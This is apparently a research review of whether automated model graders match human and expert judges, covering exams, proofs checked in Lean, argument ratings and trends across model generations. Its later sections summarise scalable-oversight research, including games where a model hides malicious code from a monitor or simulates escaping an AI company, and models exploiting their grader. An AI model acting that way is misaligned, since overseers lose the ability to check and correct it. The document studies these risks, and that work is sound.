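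Disagreement between models is a poor warning sign when they all favour the same reading. The three leading models gave the first disputed bar-exam answer 5.5, 6 and 5.5, so a system that refers answers to examiners only when models disagree would not have referred it. A single examiner would have given it 1, 7 or 8, depending on who marked it. Such cases need several experts, or someone with the authority to decide what the rule should be. Kalshi, for example, has a committee that reviews ambiguous outcomes.

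### Reporting how graders handled unclear cases

Developers often publish scores without saying how they handled cases where the correct verdict was unclear. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation research, which found that fewer than 8% of studies using a model grader explicitly checked it against human judgment.

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They developed it with 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. For full credit, a report must explain how the developer handled questions with ambiguous answers, for example by excluding those on which expert reviewers disagreed.

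If people graded the answers, the report must also state how many graders there were, their qualifications, whether they knew who or what had written the answers, how often they agreed, and how the developer settled disagreements. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a majority vote can suppress a legitimate minority view, while a single decision-maker may have too much influence. If a model graded the answers, the report must identify the model and any changes to it, include an example prompt, and explain how the developer combined repeated gradings. It must also state whether anyone compared the grader with human experts or another automated grader, and how closely they agreed.

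These rules concern only the quality of the report, so a developer who never validated the grader can still get full credit by briefly explaining why. The standard also doesn't require separate agreement figures for clear and ambiguous items. In the worked example, a developer could report that the grader agreed with experts 91% of the time without disclosing that agreement was 62% on the ambiguous items.

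## When are human judges no better than automated graders?

The gap between an automated grader and human judges depends on the judges as well as the grader. People who know little about a subject or grade quickly can be less accurate than a model, and experts often disagree with each other. In formal mathematics, a program now checks proofs too long for anyone to read.

### Lay markers against GPT-4.1

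Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested model graders on four kinds of open-ended work that experts had already marked. RAND, an American research organisation, released the study in April. The work consisted of:

- 235 persuasive essays by school students
- 48 answers to specialist biology questions, written by a small, older model
- 596 responses to harmful requests, marked for how far the model complied
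- 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier

Five models graded the answers, and GPT-4.1 did best overall. All five are now well behind the frontier. In the simplest method, the model receives the rubric, the question and the answer in a single prompt and returns a mark. The researchers measured how far the models' marks were from the experts' on average, as a share of the marking scale.

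The study also included a small comparison with non-experts. Three administrative assistants each marked 47 of the essays after a short training exercise. Three research assistants, who had taken at most introductory college biology, each marked all 48 biology answers. Both groups used the same rubrics as the models.

| Who or what marked | Essays | Biology answers | Harmful requests | DNA orders |
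|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 15.9% | 18.7% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1, single rubric | 13.4% | 12.0% | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1, rubric rewritten by a model | 13.1% | 12.9% | 43.6% | 13.3% |
| GPT-4.1, automatically tuned prompt | 20.2% | 12.2% | 46.9% | 18.8% |
| GPT-4.1, rubric split into weighted parts | 13.6% | not tested | 23.5% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1, each item marked separately | not tested | 14.4% | not tested | 8.6% |

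In the most cautious statistical comparison, GPT-4.1's error on the essays was 3 points lower than the lay markers', a statistically significant difference. Its error on the biology answers was 1.5 points lower, which could be chance. The researchers calculated that the essay sample was too small to detect a 3-point difference reliably. The study's headline result is that the single-rubric method reduced error by 9 to 25 points compared with weaker model graders, not people.

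The difference in cost is much clearer. A human assistant took five hours to mark 47 essays and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost 19 cents. GPT-4.1 would still be about 400 times cheaper than people paid typical crowd-work rates. These figures leave out the cost of the expert marks needed to measure the grader's accuracy.

Dev and colleagues recommend using model graders to replace or assist lay markers in large evaluations. Their study doesn't show that model graders could replace experts, because it used the experts' marks as the standard and didn't compare any individual expert with the models.

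More complicated procedures rarely helped and sometimes made grading much worse. In one, a model rewrote the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples. In another, software searched for the prompt that worked best on answers that a model had made up. Dev and colleagues suspect that this tuned the prompt too closely to the invented answers, which may not have resembled the real ones. Marking each item separately did help some smaller models, cutting Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers from 26.3% to 15.5%. Elaborate procedures for grading proofs also helped weaker models the most.

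### Tax-law markers who disagreed

People who know a subject well can still mark answers inconsistently. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) collected 115 questions from German university tax law exams. The best of 17 models scored 39%, while students averaged between 54% and 63%, depending on the subject. The official solutions contain 752 legal statements, each worth a set number of points. GPT-4o compared each answer with the official solution and gave full, partial or no credit for each statement.

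Three people with a background in tax law marked a sample of 101 statements, chosen to favour those that had received partial credit. All three marked 20 of the statements and gave identical marks on only 3. Their intraclass correlation was 0.367, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This measure is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the statements rather than from the markers.

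GPT-4o's marks were much closer to the human ones. Over 59 statements, Kendall's tau between its marks and the average human marks was 0.718. Tau is 1 when the two sets of marks put every pair of statements in the same order, and about 0 when their orders are unrelated.

### Why an average is easier to match

A grader can match the average of several experts better than the experts match each other. Suppose each expert's mark is the true mark plus a random error of their own, and two experts' marks have a correlation of r. The correlation between a perfect grader and the average of k experts is then:

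correlation = √(k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

Two experts' scores correlate only weakly (r = 0.367) because both experts make errors. A perfect grader makes none, so its correlation with a single expert would be higher, at 0.61. Its correlation with the average of three experts would be 0.80, because averaging cancels some of the experts' errors.

An imperfect grader can still exceed 0.37. If its marks had a correlation of 0.8 with the true marks, their correlation would be 0.48 with a single expert's marks and 0.64 with the average of three experts' marks. Averaging can't remove mistakes that the experts share, so a grader that makes the same mistakes will look better than it is.

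This explains only part of the tax-law result. Only 20 statements had more than one human marker, so at least 39 of the 59 "averages" were one person's mark. The tau of 0.718 is suspiciously high, since it corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.9 if marks follow a bell curve. Even a perfect grader couldn't reach that correlation if the human marks were as noisy as the intraclass correlation suggests. The intraclass correlation may be too low, because it comes from only 20 statements. It also falls when one marker is consistently stricter than another, which doesn't affect tau.

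A fairer test would compare GPT-4o with each person on the same 20 statements, using the same measure used for the people. Wind and colleagues calculated tau between pairs of people. It was moderate for one pair and weak for the two pairs that included the third person, so one unusual marker may account for much of the disagreement. None of the three appears to have been a regular examiner. Two had worked on AI tools at a company that serves tax advisers, and the third had studied economics and done research on AI in taxation.

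### Markers who disagreed with themselves

In *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (Messer, Brown and colleagues, 2025), 28 university students marked introductory Java projects that simulated predators and prey. Each group of four marked the same 40 projects for correctness, elegance, readability and documentation, on a scale from F to A++. Universities often employ such students as markers, but 21 of the 28 had never marked before.

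Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement in the bar-exam study, averaged 0.22 for correctness and 0.10 or less for the other three qualities. Most grades were high, which lowers alpha just as a low pass rate lowers kappa. On a measure less sensitive to this, agreement was about 0.6, below the 0.667 that the researchers considered the minimum for even tentative conclusions.

Four markers from the same group gave one project a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+ for correctness. The project completed the basic tasks but opened three windows, one of which did nothing. Two markers penalised this heavily, and the other two gave more weight to what worked.

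The researchers also put one project from the first batch into the second. Of the 22 markers who didn't notice, only one gave it the same four grades both times. The grades typically changed by one or two steps, such as from B+ to A−. In interviews, 24 of the 28 markers had said they marked consistently.

The study had no automated grader, so it shows only that inexperienced markers are a poor standard for comparison. Unit tests normally give the same result when run twice, but a consistent grader can still be wrong every time, as when tests pass code that maintainers would reject.

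More experienced people can disagree too. Messer and colleagues cite a study in which 30 instructors marked two solutions to a calculus problem. Twelve gave one solution the higher mark, 13 preferred the other, and 5 rated them equal. Other studies they cite found much better agreement. Seven nursing educators agreed about 84% of the time when they assessed a physical examination. Engineering tutors gave similar marks after marking sample assignments and discussing them together.

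### Proofs that only a computer can check

Formal proof checkers are the clearest case of an automated grader that is more reliable than any human reader. A person or, increasingly, an AI system rewrites a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against basic logical rules. Human markers and model graders sometimes fill a gap in an argument without noticing, but the kernel rejects any proof with a gap.

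Lean's kernel very rarely passes a wrong proof, but it often fails a sound one because it rejects proofs that skip obvious steps. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that proofs for human readers skip many such steps and build on centuries of published work, little of which exists in a form that Lean can use. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that the original argument was wrong.

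In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, which is far too long for a person to check. The nonprofit that develops Lean ran the code through the checker and expressed "full confidence" in the result the next day.

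Lean has had bugs, and Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions one in summer 2026 that briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages to check them against each other. The same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, whereas model graders from different companies often share mistakes.

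### Errors in the longest proof

Formal checking can also show how well human readers judged a proof. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetries such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The original proof that the list of these groups is complete runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how, in October 2026, the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that turned the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

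The work exposed many errors in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as typos, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) reports that a key claim in John Walter's 1986 proof of the theorem was false, with the group PSL₂(49) as a counterexample. Axiom worked with the mathematicians Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem that repaired the argument.

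Mathematicians had already found one large gap themselves, in the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. They announced the classification in 1983, and a 1,221-page work filled the gap in 2004. The theorem turned out to be true, but the experts had accepted a flawed proof.

### What the checker can't decide

Lean can verify that a formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, if a theorem accidentally applied only to even primes greater than 2, Lean would accept a proof of any claim about them, because no such numbers exist. A definition can also be too broad. If the formal definition of one family of simple groups included extra groups, the classification would be easier to prove and weaker than mathematicians think.

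In October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Five outside physicists spent the next two weeks assessing the result. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean code corresponded to the actual problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language. They could still vouch for the result because they only had to understand the statement and its definitions, and Lean could check the proof.

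The developers of Lean divide the work similarly in their benchmark, where new problems go through a careful review and a program verifies the solutions. A program can also compare a statement with one that people already trust. Mereja reports that Anthropic used this method to confirm that its formal proof was of Fermat's Last Theorem as it appears in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Without a trusted version, someone has to read the statement. A system that interprets a problem for itself can answer a different question from the one intended, as with the 50 correct answers to questions that Erdős had not meant to ask.

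Proof checkers also still can't handle much of mathematics. Many areas lack the building blocks in Lean, according to a researcher quoted in Scientific American who works at Math, Inc., a company that formalises proofs. Nor can a checker judge whether a proof is clear or gives fair credit. In the second batch of First Proof, a test of AI systems on ten hard problems, two or three referees reviewed each question. When an answer needed revision, they recorded whether it contained mathematical mistakes or inadequate citations, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences.

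### Which people, how many and how careful

An automated grader can look better or worse than people depending on how many human judges it is compared with. If experts agreed only as well as the tax-law markers, a grader whose marks correlated at 0.7 with the true marks would beat a single expert (0.61) but lose to the average of three experts (0.80).

| Work | Human judges | Number and care | Result |
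|---|---|---|---|
| School essays, Dev and colleagues | Administrative assistants | One per essay, about 6 minutes each | GPT-4.1 slightly more accurate |
| Biology answers, Dev and colleagues | Research assistants with little biology | Three per answer, about 5 minutes each | GPT-4.1 at least as accurate |
| Tax-law answers, Wind and colleagues | People with a tax-law background | One for most statements | GPT-4o ranked statements much as they did |
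| Professional work, GDPval | Experienced professionals | Over an hour per comparison | Grader 5 points below the experts' agreement with each other |
| University-level proofs, QEDBENCH | Mathematicians with doctoral-level training | Usually two, and a third for disagreements | Best grader passed 38% of the proofs they failed |
| AI-written code, METR | The projects' own maintainers | Corrected for inconsistent reviews | Tests passed 24 points more than maintainers accepted |
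| Conceptual arguments, LMCA | Mainly one researcher, with checks by colleagues | 5 to 15 minutes per rating | Models below the experts' agreement with each other |

Some of these results could change if the human comparison were different. The GDPval gap would probably be larger if it were measured against the majority view of a panel, and GPT-4.1's advantage on the biology answers might disappear if the human markers were biologists.

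## Should the gap close as models improve?

Most of the model graders in these comparisons were at least about a year old by December 2026, so newer models may already have narrowed some of the gaps. How much we should expect the gaps to narrow depends on whether researchers keep measuring the same tasks.

### Old tasks and new ones

A developer can measure the grader gap on the same tasks every year, or on whatever tasks that year's models find hard. Suppose human judges agree with each other 90% of the time on every task, and a model grader agrees with them 89% of the time on tasks it could do itself and 75% of the time on the others. If the best grader of 2025 can do 20% of the tasks in a benchmark from that year and the best grader of 2026 can do 90%, the gap on that benchmark shrinks from about 12 percentage points to about 2. If developers then write a new benchmark and the 2026 grader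 can do only 20% of it, the gap on the new benchmark is about 12 points again.

| Grader | Benchmark | Tasks the grader could do | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2025 | 20% | 12.2 points |
| 2026 | 2025 | 90% | 2.4 points |
| 2026 | 2026 | 20% | 12.2 points |

Suppose automated graders and human judges differ by 1 point on the 90% of an old benchmark's tasks that models now find easy, and by 15 points on the 10% they still find hard. The average gap is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.4 points. The gap on the old benchmark has nearly closed, but a developer who tests models on a new, harder benchmark gets verdicts as unreliable as those of a year earlier.

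Test makers do replace benchmarks like this. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual reasoning test as having text-only questions, answers that are easy to grade, and problems that experts can solve within several hours. Models have now saturated many such tests, so Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these features. If test makers give up easy grading, the average gap on new tests will probably grow even if no grader gets worse.

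Another option is to use unsolved mathematical problems whose solutions a program can check. The gap can stay small on these problems however hard they are. The gap may also narrow without automated graders improving, if experts disagree more about work at the edge of their own ability.

### Ratings of conceptual arguments since 2024

Cooper and colleagues tested many models on the same fixed set of LMCA critiques. They scored each model on their ranking measure, which penalises putting two critiques in the wrong order. Lower scores are better, and random ratings score 0.173.

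| Model | Version from | Ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (preview) | January 2024 | 0.152 |
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 0.146 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.103 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.122 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.094 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 0.099 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.080 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.02, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain, but the overall trend is clear. GPT-4 was hardly better than random, and GPT-5's error was a little over half that of GPT-4o a year earlier.

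The team compared models with people using their other measure, the weighted loss. Against Cooper's first ratings, three colleagues had losses of 0.139, 0.151 and 0.159. GPT-5's losses on the same critiques were 0.208, 0.211 and 0.204 respectively, which is 28% to 50% higher. GPT-4o's loss on the whole dataset was 0.365. If a loss of about 0.15 is the human level, models closed roughly 70% of the gap in one year.

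Some of that gain may come from better-calibrated scores, since the average critique in the dataset is poor and a model that scores generously does badly on this measure. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few frontier models had a smaller squared error on the overall rating than a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average rating.

In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues reported that scores on their Conceptual Reasoning Index, which is mostly LMCA, had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024 with no sign of flattening. The best models were still well below LMCA's ceiling. This is a little surprising, because in September 2025 the team had described the top models as "beginning to get close to expert performance". But the dataset had since grown from 951 rated critiques to 1,461, and the headline measure had changed. The team had also planned to add harder arguments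 so that experts would stay ahead of the best models. Under that plan, the test would get harder as models improved.

### Newer graders on other kinds of work

In mathematics, the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro's marks correlated only slightly better with human marks than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the two models made different errors. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* found that, on the same proofs, the older model marked 0.34 points higher than the newer one on the 0–7 scale. It gave partial credit to work that the newer model marked at zero, and it withheld full marks more often. The newer model's marks were closer to the human marks on every measure.

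Stronger models seem to help most when graders have no reference solution. Grayzel notes that Naik and colleagues found cheap models about 10% less accurate than frontier ones without a reference solution. With one, Grayzel's best cheap graders did as well as the frontier models. Better models should therefore help more with new theorems than with Olympiad problems.

Newer models have caught up with human markers on some coursework. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked computer-science exam answers without special training, and their marks differed from people's no more than people's marks differed from each other. An open model managed this only after training on some of the marks from the same exam. The models' ranking changed between exams, so the researchers advise checking a grader on the exam it will mark.

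On professional work, the closest thing to a repeat of the GDPval grader study is a small check in *Joules-to-GDP* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), against 65.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 grader. The 72% figure treats a tie as a win, which makes agreement easier, and with only 32 comparisons the true rate could be from about 55% to 84%, so the check doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed.

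*MKA* (2026) reports much higher agreement on 50 professional tasks, but its judges decided whether each deliverable met separate criteria. The automated grader agreed with human judges on 96.2% of criteria, and the human judges agreed with each other on 99.8%. The gap is 3.6 points, and because the human judges almost never disagreed, nearly all of the grader's disagreement with them comes from its mistakes.

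The most direct evidence about tasks that are hard now comes from *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026), from the company Surge AI. Its benchmark has 60 software tasks, each built around a place where a frontier model failed. The requests are deliberately vague, such as "Make this faster", and an agent can fail by ignoring a danger that the request didn't mention. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 52.2% of its attempts, and 13 of the 19 models passed less than 20%.

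Three model graders each agreed with an engineer on 85–86% of the individual criteria, about as often as two engineers agreed with each other. There was therefore no measurable gap on this work, which most models fail.

Experienced engineers had done much of the judging beforehand, though, by writing 1,287 criteria for the 60 tasks and notes on what to look for in each codebase, down to the file and line. The graders only had to apply these, whereas the maintainers in METR's study had to notice the problems themselves. Small errors on single criteria also add up, as with the business-case checklists, because an attempt must meet about six criteria to pass.

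### When a stronger model is a worse match

A more capable model can be further from the human marks than a less capable one. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven model graders with teaching assistants on 56 student projects marked out of 100:

| Grader | Average distance from the assistants' marks | Correlation with the assistants' marks |
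|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9 points | 0.69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 points | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.4 points | 0.74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48.1 points | 0.61 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol marked far more harshly than the assistants. Opus 5.5 still had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, so a developer could correct most of its harshness by rescaling. The automated graders also lacked a report of what happened when the students' code ran, and used a slightly different rubric. The stronger models may well have noticed real faults that the assistants missed or forgave, but this comparison can't show whether they did.

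Two studies found that larger models grade better, but one of them found no reliable gain from newer releases. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), agreement with the correct preference rose steadily with model size on four benchmarks. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 4-billion one raised accuracy on one benchmark from 46% to 62%, with smaller gains from later steps up in size. It also tested successive releases of MiniMax's models and found no reliable gain from any one to the next, with differences of at most 2.2 points. The next release of a model therefore may not grade better than the current one.

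### Training a judge of arguments

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, from the team behind LMCA, describes an attempt to improve a grader directly. The team had Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model of moderate size, rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. The final rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Training moved the probabilities towards digits near the expert's rating. Because the model doesn't write out any reasoning, the experts only had to supply ratings, which are much cheaper than written explanations.

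The team repeated the training on five different divisions of the data, always testing on critiques the model hadn't trained on, and the model improved in all five. It closed about half the difference in ranking error between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. The training sets were small. In one division, training on 343 critiques cut the error from 0.111 to 0.076. Training for four times as long, on only 262 critiques, cut it to 0.053, but the team tried this on only that division.

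Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques. The table covers critiques in one test set that the expert rated 0.1 or lower.

| Writer of the critique | Number | Original model's average rating | Original model rated 0.9 or higher | Trained model rated 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

This is useful to learn, since most attempts at a hard task are bad and false passes do the most damage there. But the trained model may simply have learned that critiques in a language model's style are usually weak, which is true in this dataset.

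The team had the test critiques reworded and translated into Mandarin. The trained model kept its advantage over the original model on the reworded critiques, so it hasn't just memorised the experts' or the models' phrasing. The Mandarin results were mixed, and the trained model did worse than the original model in two of the five divisions. Longer training cut the Mandarin error in another division from 0.084 to 0.055, so it might also help in those two, but the team didn't try it there.

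The check is weaker than it sounds because rewording a critique also barely changed the original model's ratings, so wording was not what misled that model. The team acknowledges that cues that survive rewording, such as how general or predictable an objection is, could still explain part of the gain. Critiques by new human authors and by newer models would be a better test.

### Why the gap might close

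Graders do better on questions they can handle themselves, as the finance questions and Olympiad proofs showed, and newer models can handle more questions. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model compared two answers by a smaller one, written with and without feedback from a user. It preferred the answer written with feedback 87.7% of the time on questions where it could improve its own answer unaided, and 72.2% of the time where it needed the feedback. A better model can improve its own answers unaided on more questions, so its grading should improve on any fixed set. However, the researchers had no independent verdicts and assumed that feedback made the answers better.

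Training is a second reason for optimism, since a few hundred expert ratings substantially improved the Qwen judge. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) trained small models on 1,483 of an examiner's marks. They reached a weighted kappa of up to 0.73 with that examiner on new answers, while qualified human markers averaged 0.55 with each other. But the models had learned one examiner's habits, and the human markers had only the rubric. A grader trained this way closely imitates whoever supplied the marks, so it is valuable only if that person's judgment is sound.

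Developers can also give graders more time and better tools. The grader for Heiner and colleagues' leaderboard reads the agent's whole session, runs the code, and on some tasks opens the finished application and takes screenshots. This partly fixes the weakness suspected in the GDPval grader, which may not have looked at the files it was judging.

Extra reasoning time has helped less consistently. Grayzel found that it helped GPT-OSS-120B a lot and Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly at all. It made almost no difference on the items where Vaugrante and Hagendorff's graders disagreed. On conceptual arguments, it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt 2025 models. Claude Sonnet 4's ranking error, for example, rose from 0.098 to 0.112 when the model could reason at length. Cooper and colleagues guessed that developers mostly train reasoning on mathematics and code, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

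This may be changing. In the team's later test, Claude Opus 4.8's error was 23% lower when it reasoned before rating (0.050) than when it rated immediately (0.065), though this result comes from one model on a small sample.

### Why it might stay open

Models may be improving faster at producing work than at judging it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI ability, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. But those three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models easily because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to verify. The conceptual reasoning scores have risen in a straight line, which fits this warning, but this is weak evidence because a score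 with a fixed maximum can't speed up for long.

Shared errors are another obstacle. The mistakes of better models tend to be more alike, so a panel of the best graders may become a less useful check even as each grader improves.

Developers will also optimise against their graders more heavily. The team that built the Qwen judge wants to use judges like it to train other models, and expects those models' exploiting its weaknesses to be a major problem. So far, the judge has only rated critiques that weren't optimised to score well with it. If a model trained on its ratings learns which bad critiques still score well, the gap will reopen on those critiques.

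Expert verdicts are scarcest at the frontier, as the Erdős problems showed. The Qwen result weakens this objection, because the judge needed few ratings. But the ratings were of critiques that an expert could assess in about ten minutes, and few experts could assess a new research proof that quickly.

Ambiguity is a weaker reason to expect a lasting gap than it seems. After long discussions, the LMCA raters still disagreed widely about three of the 52 critiques that they had all been asked to rate. They disagreed about what a text meant in one case, how convincing a thought experiment was in another, and whether the position had already allowed for the objection in the third. No grader can match every expert on such items, but the experts can't match each other either, so ambiguity limits a grader's agreement with experts without necessarily creating a gap. It also makes progress harder to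 see, because near that limit a better grader and a slightly worse one get the same score.

### When the judged system outgrows the judge

Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, built a mathematical model of when this works. They treat supervision as a game between a judge and a system that tries to get past it, and give each player a rating of the kind used in chess:

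chance that the judge wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − J) / 400))

J is the judge's rating at this game and S is the system's. If the ratings are equal, the judge wins half the time. If the system is 400 points ahead, the judge wins one time in eleven.

A player's rating at a game depends on general ability in three stages. Below some level of ability, the player can't play at all, like a toddler at chess, and improvement doesn't raise the rating. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line with ability. At some higher level, the player has mastered the game, like an adult at noughts and crosses, and further ability adds nothing. Engels and colleagues found this pattern in a simple counting game where programs written by language models played each other.

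In the middle stage, the slopes of the two lines determine what happens as models improve. Suppose the system is always 200 points ahead of the judge in general ability, and the two would be evenly matched at the game if both had the judge's current ability. The table shows the judge's chances, calculated from the formula.

| Rating points gained per point of general ability | Judge's chance now | Judge's chance after both gain 400 points of ability |
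|---|---|---|
| Judge 1, system 0.5 | 36% | 64% |
| Judge 1, system 1 | 24% | 24% |
| Judge 0.5, system 1 | 24% | 9% |

Better models make supervision easier when general ability helps the judge more than it helps the system, and harder in the opposite case. If the system improves and the judge does not, the judge's odds fall or stay the same. If the system's slope is 1, each 400 points it gains in general ability then divides the judge's odds by ten.

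Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes in four games played by language models. In a debate game, two models argued for opposite answers and a third chose between them. More capable judges did better, and more capable debaters had no advantage, which is the favourable pattern. In a game where one model hid a malicious function in a program and another looked for it, ability helped the attacker more than the defender. Stronger attackers were more likely to write a hidden function that worked, but they were no better at concealing it.

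The team then asked how a trusted model could supervise one 400 points stronger, using a chain of intermediate models in which each supervises the next. The chain works only if every step succeeds, so the probabilities of success multiply. The best chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% with hidden code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape from an AI company. The debate figure is poor because a judge that guesses is right half the time. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

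These numbers don't carry over directly to grading. The systems in these games were trying to fool the judge, whereas a model answering a benchmark question usually isn't, unless training has taught it to please the grader. Engels and colleagues also measured general ability with users' votes on Chatbot Arena and used models that are now old, and they note that many of the hidden functions would be obvious to a person.

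The comparison of slopes does carry over. In this model, a human judge's general ability stays the same from year to year, so people would also fall behind improving systems. The gap between model graders and people could then close because both are being fooled.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that showing a weak judge a critic's argument about a stronger model's answer, along with the answer itself, helps the judge reward that model. Such methods may not yet be used outside research, however. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using a scalable oversight method in production.

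### Forecasts, and what would change them

The clearest forecast comes from the LMCA team (Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen, Alex Kastner, Joe Benton and Ethan Perez). In August 2026 they extrapolated the trend in scores and estimated that models would start to reach the test's ceiling about a year later. They call the estimate loose, and it assumes that scores will keep rising at the same rate. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

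These forecasts are compatible. If LMCA saturates in 2027, models will match experts on the critiques the team has already collected, many of which it chose because they confused the best judges of the time. A second set could be built in the same way, by having the best judges of 2027 rate new critiques and keeping some of those on which they disagree. If models again scored well below the experts, the gap would have closed only on the old tasks. If models matched the experts on the new set from the start, the case for a permanent gap would be much weaker.

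A similar test could settle how much the engineers' preparation mattered in *sudo L7*. Graders and engineers could judge the same attempts without the criteria or the notes. If the graders still agreed with the engineers as often as the engineers agreed with each other, sceptics should change their minds.

To test the effect of optimisation, someone would have to train a model on the Qwen judge's ratings and have experts rate the critiques it then writes, without knowing their source. If the experts' ratings rose along with the judge's, the worry about exploitation would look exaggerated. If they rose and then fell, as the gold scores did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, then matching experts on a fixed test would be weak evidence of how the judge performs once developers train against it.
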